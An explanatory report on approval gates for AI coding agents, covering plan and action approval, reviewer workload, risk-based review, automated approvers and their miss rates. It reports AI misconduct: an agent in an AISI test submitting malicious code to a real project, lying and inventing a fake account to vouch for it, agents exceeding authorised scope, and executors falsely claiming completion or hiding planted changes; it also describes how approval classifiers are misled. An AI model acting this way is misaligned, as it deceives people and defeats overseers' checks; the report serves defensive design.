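The mistake in Case A is easiest to catch in the specification. If the plan is to "store the charged keys in the login session", anyone who knows that customers restart their phones can object within a minute. Once the code is written, the same mistake is harder to notice because the diff looks reasonable. Sion and April's contract belongs at the specification stage, because a person approves it before coding starts.

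People seem to engage with plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of the rejected plans were probably sound, but the user wanted the work done differently. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

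In case B, approving individual actions is the only one of the four that shows a person the install command before it runs. A plan approved earlier may not mention the package. A reviewer of the finished change can still keep the package out of the product, but by then the attacker's installation script has run on the executor's machine. However, the approval prompt for an action may show little more than a package name, which the approver would have to look up to judge.

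The person who approves a release can't reread everything in it, but they can judge what no single diff shows, such as whether two changes to the customer records conflict or whether the team could undo the release the same night if billing went wrong.

Few experienced users want to approve every step. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a system that adjusts how often a coding agent asks for input, surveyed 21 of them. Eleven preferred to be consulted at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. The respondents' most common worry was subtle bugs that pass review.

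### Ten hours of review a day

Suppose agents produce 30 changes a day and a careful review of each takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all takes 10 hours. If each developer can spend two hours a day reviewing, the team needs five developers to keep up.

With four hours available, the team can review 12 changes a day carefully. The other 18 wait, and after a five-day week the queue holds 90. Or the reviewers can clear all 30 each day by spending eight minutes on each. That looks better to a manager, because there is no queue and every change has an approval.

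*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites one practitioner whose weekly commits had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000, and another who said pull requests were piling up because agents wrote code faster than people reviewed it. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code, and half admitted that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

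Reading a short plan for each of the same 30 changes takes an hour and a half, at three minutes per plan. The number of action approvals depends on how much the agent can do without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of OpenAI's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed to go outside the sandbox. If each change takes 100 actions, the same proportion gives 216 prompts a day. At 20 seconds each, they take only 72 minutes in total, but they interrupt somebody about every two minutes of an eight-hour day.

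### Putting the hours where mistakes cost most

A team can save time by reserving human approval for changes to payments, access control, dependencies and CI files. Payment errors take customers' money, and a fault in access control can expose everything it protects. Dependencies bring in code that nobody on the team wrote, and CI files control the automated checks.

Suppose 6 of the 30 daily changes fall into these groups. The team could spend 40 minutes on each, or four hours in total, and another hour on three chosen at random from the remaining 24. The other 21 would merge after automated tests and an AI review. Daily review time would fall from ten hours to five, while the riskiest changes would get twice as much time as before.

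*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends a similar division, with quick reviews for routine updates and closer scrutiny of authentication, cryptography, infrastructure and pipelines. It also calls for studies of whether developers would bypass such rules.

The gate should decide which changes are risky, because an executor could describe its own change as routine. Checking file paths is a good start, but it misses some risky changes. A function that rounds numbers might sit in a general folder and still alter what customers pay. An attacker who knows the list of protected paths can also target code outside it. The random sample can catch some of the changes that the path check misses. With three reviews for every 24 changes, each bad change has a one-in-eight chance of reaching a person, and if an attacker submits ten, there is about a 74% chance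 that somebody reviews at least one. The sample also lets the team estimate how many faulty changes get through without human review.

Developers don't seem to allocate their attention this way on their own. When Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers gave agents for 11 kinds of work, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while the kind of work explained 2.1%. For six of seven types of action, the 65 respondents who work on safety-critical systems were more likely than the others to approve without close review. Setting the allocation in the gate is therefore better than relying on each developer's habits.

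Rules written in advance can be poor too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies the participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action by hand or having a model review it. A team can test its list of risky changes against last year's incidents to see which of the changes involved would have been sent to a person.

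### How closely people look before approving

Wu and colleagues asked respondents about seven types of action, including reading secrets, running destructive commands and changing CI files. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other respondents, 67% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. More respondents did so for access to the internet and connected tools (36%) than for any other type, and the fewest did so for reading secrets or other sensitive files (21%).

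In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of respondents who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more prompts, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

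The survey respondents described their own habits, and they aren't a representative sample of developers. Approving a familiar command at a glance may also be sensible. The survey can't show how many dangerous actions they approved.

Approval rates don't measure how carefully people review prompts either. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. If 97% of the prompts are harmless, a careful person would approve that many too. To find out whether people are checking, somebody has to give them a prompt they should reject.

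Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would refuse a clearly dangerous command while working on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the vendor running the study replaced the text of a permission prompt with such a command, which did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

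The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers might do better when their company's database is at risk. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain by low stakes alone, since the stakes were the same throughout. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic sells the automated alternative that it tested in the same study.

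Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may affect code review too, but the evidence is less direct. Salerno and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall, although they had said they would. They also cite Gao and colleagues, who found that pull requests co-authored by AI merged faster and received fewer comments and reviews than those written by people alone. The AI-assisted changes might have been simpler, so this doesn't show that reviewers trusted them too much.

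Wu and colleagues' respondents who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskiest types of action without close review. This may be because careful people both inspect diffs and review actions closely, or because, as Wu and colleagues suggest, a diff gives people something concrete to check.

### Models that approve actions

Many users bypass permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Other users had written rules broad enough to allow almost any command, such as one that permits anything run through Python. A sandbox reduces the number of prompts, but some legitimate actions have to run outside it.

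In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced an alternative in which a model makes these decisions for the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system processes a request.

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because a reviewer can see them later in the diff. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model whose only job is to allow or block them. It first makes a quick decision, leaning toward blocking. If it decides to block, it reconsiders the action with step-by-step reasoning.

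The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or tool output, where planted instructions usually arrive. If a web page tells the agent to send the company's passwords to an unknown address, the classifier sees a command to send passwords somewhere the user didn't mention, but not the page itself.

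OpenAI's equivalent in Codex is Auto-review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the agent keeps the same sandbox and limits, and only the reviewer of its requests to cross them changes. A separate agent reviews each request, considering what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the model judges | Most actions other than reading files or editing the project | Requests to act outside the sandbox |
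| When a person has to step in | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or when the agent asks | When the agent stops after a denial and asks |
| Share of dangerous actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases of an overeager agent; 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 9.7% of synthetic overeager cases; 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |
| Share of acceptable actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

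An overeager agent exceeds what the user authorised while trying to help, for example by deleting shared branches when asked to tidy up. The two companies used different cases, so readers can't tell from the table which system is better. The figures in the last row also measure different things, because Anthropic's covers all sorts of actions and OpenAI's covers only requests to leave the sandbox. Users should perhaps have refused some of the requests that OpenAI's reviewer refused, too. Anthropic's miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

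Escalating to a person after repeated blocks deals with false blocks and with an agent that keeps trying after it is blocked. It doesn't help with misses, because the person never hears about a dangerous action that the model allowed. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied seven. The agent found another way to proceed in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

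Harder tests have given much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test of auto mode with 128 scenarios that varied how much an action could affect and how risky it was. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. It missed so many partly because the classifier doesn't judge the kinds of action that made up 93 of the 253 tested. But even among the other 160, it missed 70.3% of the excessive actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the agent, and Claude Opus, with human checks, decided which actions were excessive.

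### Better than an inattentive person, but less independent

The argument for letting a model approve actions rests mainly on Anthropic's experiment with the testers. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed.

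The testers also missed 110 of the 116 dangerous commands that the model missed. Their errors were nearly independent of the model's (*r* is about 0.09 in the formula for joint misses), but they missed so many commands that their review helped very little. If an attentive person could catch 80% of dangerous commands, also independently of the model, only about 2% would get past both.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task, and another model graded the harm.

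The classifier's own effect on prompt injection is harder to measure. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but attacks on the company's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks off. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

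The argument against automated approval is that the same company now supplies both the agent and its approver. A weakness in the models' shared training could affect both, and an attacker can study the approver in private. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. They also warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look benign or work inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

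The person who gave an instruction also knows what they meant by it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite a branch's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

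How much independence is lost depends on which other approvals remain. The developer answering the prompts started the task and often shares the agent's understanding of it, so was never a very independent check. Letting a model answer routine approval prompts therefore loses little if somebody else still reviews the payment code and the package list before the merge. But if Copilot's approval also counts at the merge gate, the same change can reach customers without a person having looked at anything after the first request.

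### The AISI incident of July 2026

An AI agent spent 34 hours in July trying to get a stranger to approve malicious code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running the agent and disclosed what happened in its *Incident Report* (2026).

AISI was testing seven models on two cybersecurity challenges, in which an agent tries to break into a simulated network. It gave the agents open internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. The public can't use the models in this configuration. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside the permitted scope. Agents also went outside it in some correctly configured runs.

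Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 mistook a real open-source project for part of the challenge and submitted malicious code to it.

The pull request was presented as a fix for a crash. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the project as myNetwork, a network scanner, and the person who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas. Demir had no role in the project. According to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, which carries his Reuters interview, he was looking for open-source work to improve his chances of an internship.

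When Demir warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then invented a second user, who claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The agent planned to post this endorsement a few minutes after its own reply so that it would look independent, according to the part of AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent then used its original account to thank the invented user for the "independent verification".

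Demir told Reuters that he began to doubt himself after both accounts disagreed with him. He ran the code in his own sandbox, with Claude helping him evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The project's maintainer then rejected the change and closed it. AISI's monitoring had meanwhile flagged unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour.

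AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. It can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated projects two months later, the model again used fake accounts and deceptive pull requests (Gooding, 2026, *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges Into Supply Chain Attacks*).

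### Counting approvals and knowing who approves

On the project's page, two people seemed to favour the change and one to oppose it, but a single agent was using both of the accounts in favour. A rule that accepted the change after endorsements from any two accounts would have let it through. The attempt failed because neither of the agent's accounts had permission to merge, and the one person whose decision counted said no.

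The fintech startup described earlier had nearly the opposite problem. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) reports that 71 of the 263 merges (27%) made after the team began to require approval from someone other than the author rested only on an agent's approval. The approving account belonged to the tech lead, a real person with the authority to approve, so checking it against a list of employees would have found nothing wrong.

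The gate therefore has to check that a person made each decision, as well as link accounts to parties. A team can require the approver to touch a physical security key for each high-risk approval, which an agent that has taken over the developer's login can't do. The touch shows that somebody was present, though they may still have approved out of habit.

The gate should also read approvals only from its own records. In AISI's test, the agent posed as a bot and left a message for other AI agents to find, saying that the change had been approved and was waiting to be merged. A model that looks for consent in a conversation could accept such a message as approval, much as Anthropic's classifier sometimes accepts a vague remark as permission.

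### What an approval screen must show

For case B, the screen for approving the finished change might look like this:

```
Request:     issue 412, "Charged twice after connection dropped"
             written by an outside user; contains hidden text [show]
Version:     files with digest b902...
Changed:     charge.py, 14 lines
             package list, 1 line  <- needs a person's approval
New package: acme-retry 1.0.3, first published 2 days ago
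             runs a script when installed
Tests:       all 31 of the verifier's tests passed
             not tested: what acme-retry does
Approvals:   AI reviewer: yes.  People: none
Undo:        the code can be restored; charges already made cannot
Executor's comment, unchecked: "Adds a standard retry library."
```

Ordinary software can fill in most of this screen, and the executor supplies only the last line. The software gets the changed files from the commit, the package's age from the registry, the approvals from the gate, and the test results from the verifier's signed statement. A person who knows the payment service has to write the warning about charges once, and the screen can then show it for every change to that file.

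The executor's account of its own work is too unreliable to be the only thing the approver sees. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Codex reported in 11 of 36 steps that it had finished the task, although its code passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests had passed every time, so the report was sincere in a sense, but it would still have misled the approver. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 41% often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. A compromised executor can do worse. Codex, for example, followed planted instructions and did not mention in its summary the delay it had added.

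Developers still want agents to explain themselves. One of Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted the agent to "clearly explain what it changed before asking me to approve it". The executor can provide information that no other component can, such as which assumption it made when the bug report was vague. Its explanation is worth including if the screen labels it as the executor's and puts it after the independent facts, so that it doesn't influence how the approver reads the evidence.

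The screen also has to leave things out. Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* that people can't inspect everything an agent produces and should see selected evidence, along with the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. Whoever selects that evidence can influence the approver's decision. An executor that chose what to display could put the 14 harmless lines at the top and the new package on the third page. The selection should therefore follow fixed rules, and a new package should always be shown.

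For an individual action, the screen should show the full command, what it will affect and whether it is reversible. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, also recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Without this distinction, an agent that is refused permission to install `acme-retry` might try another unknown package. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may keep clicking "yes" out of fatigue.

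A team can test its approval screen the way Anthropic tested its prompts. The gate can occasionally show an approver a change they should refuse, with the merge disabled, and record what they do. If most approvers miss a two-day-old package marked as needing their approval, the team should send them fewer changes or redesign the screen before relying on their approval.
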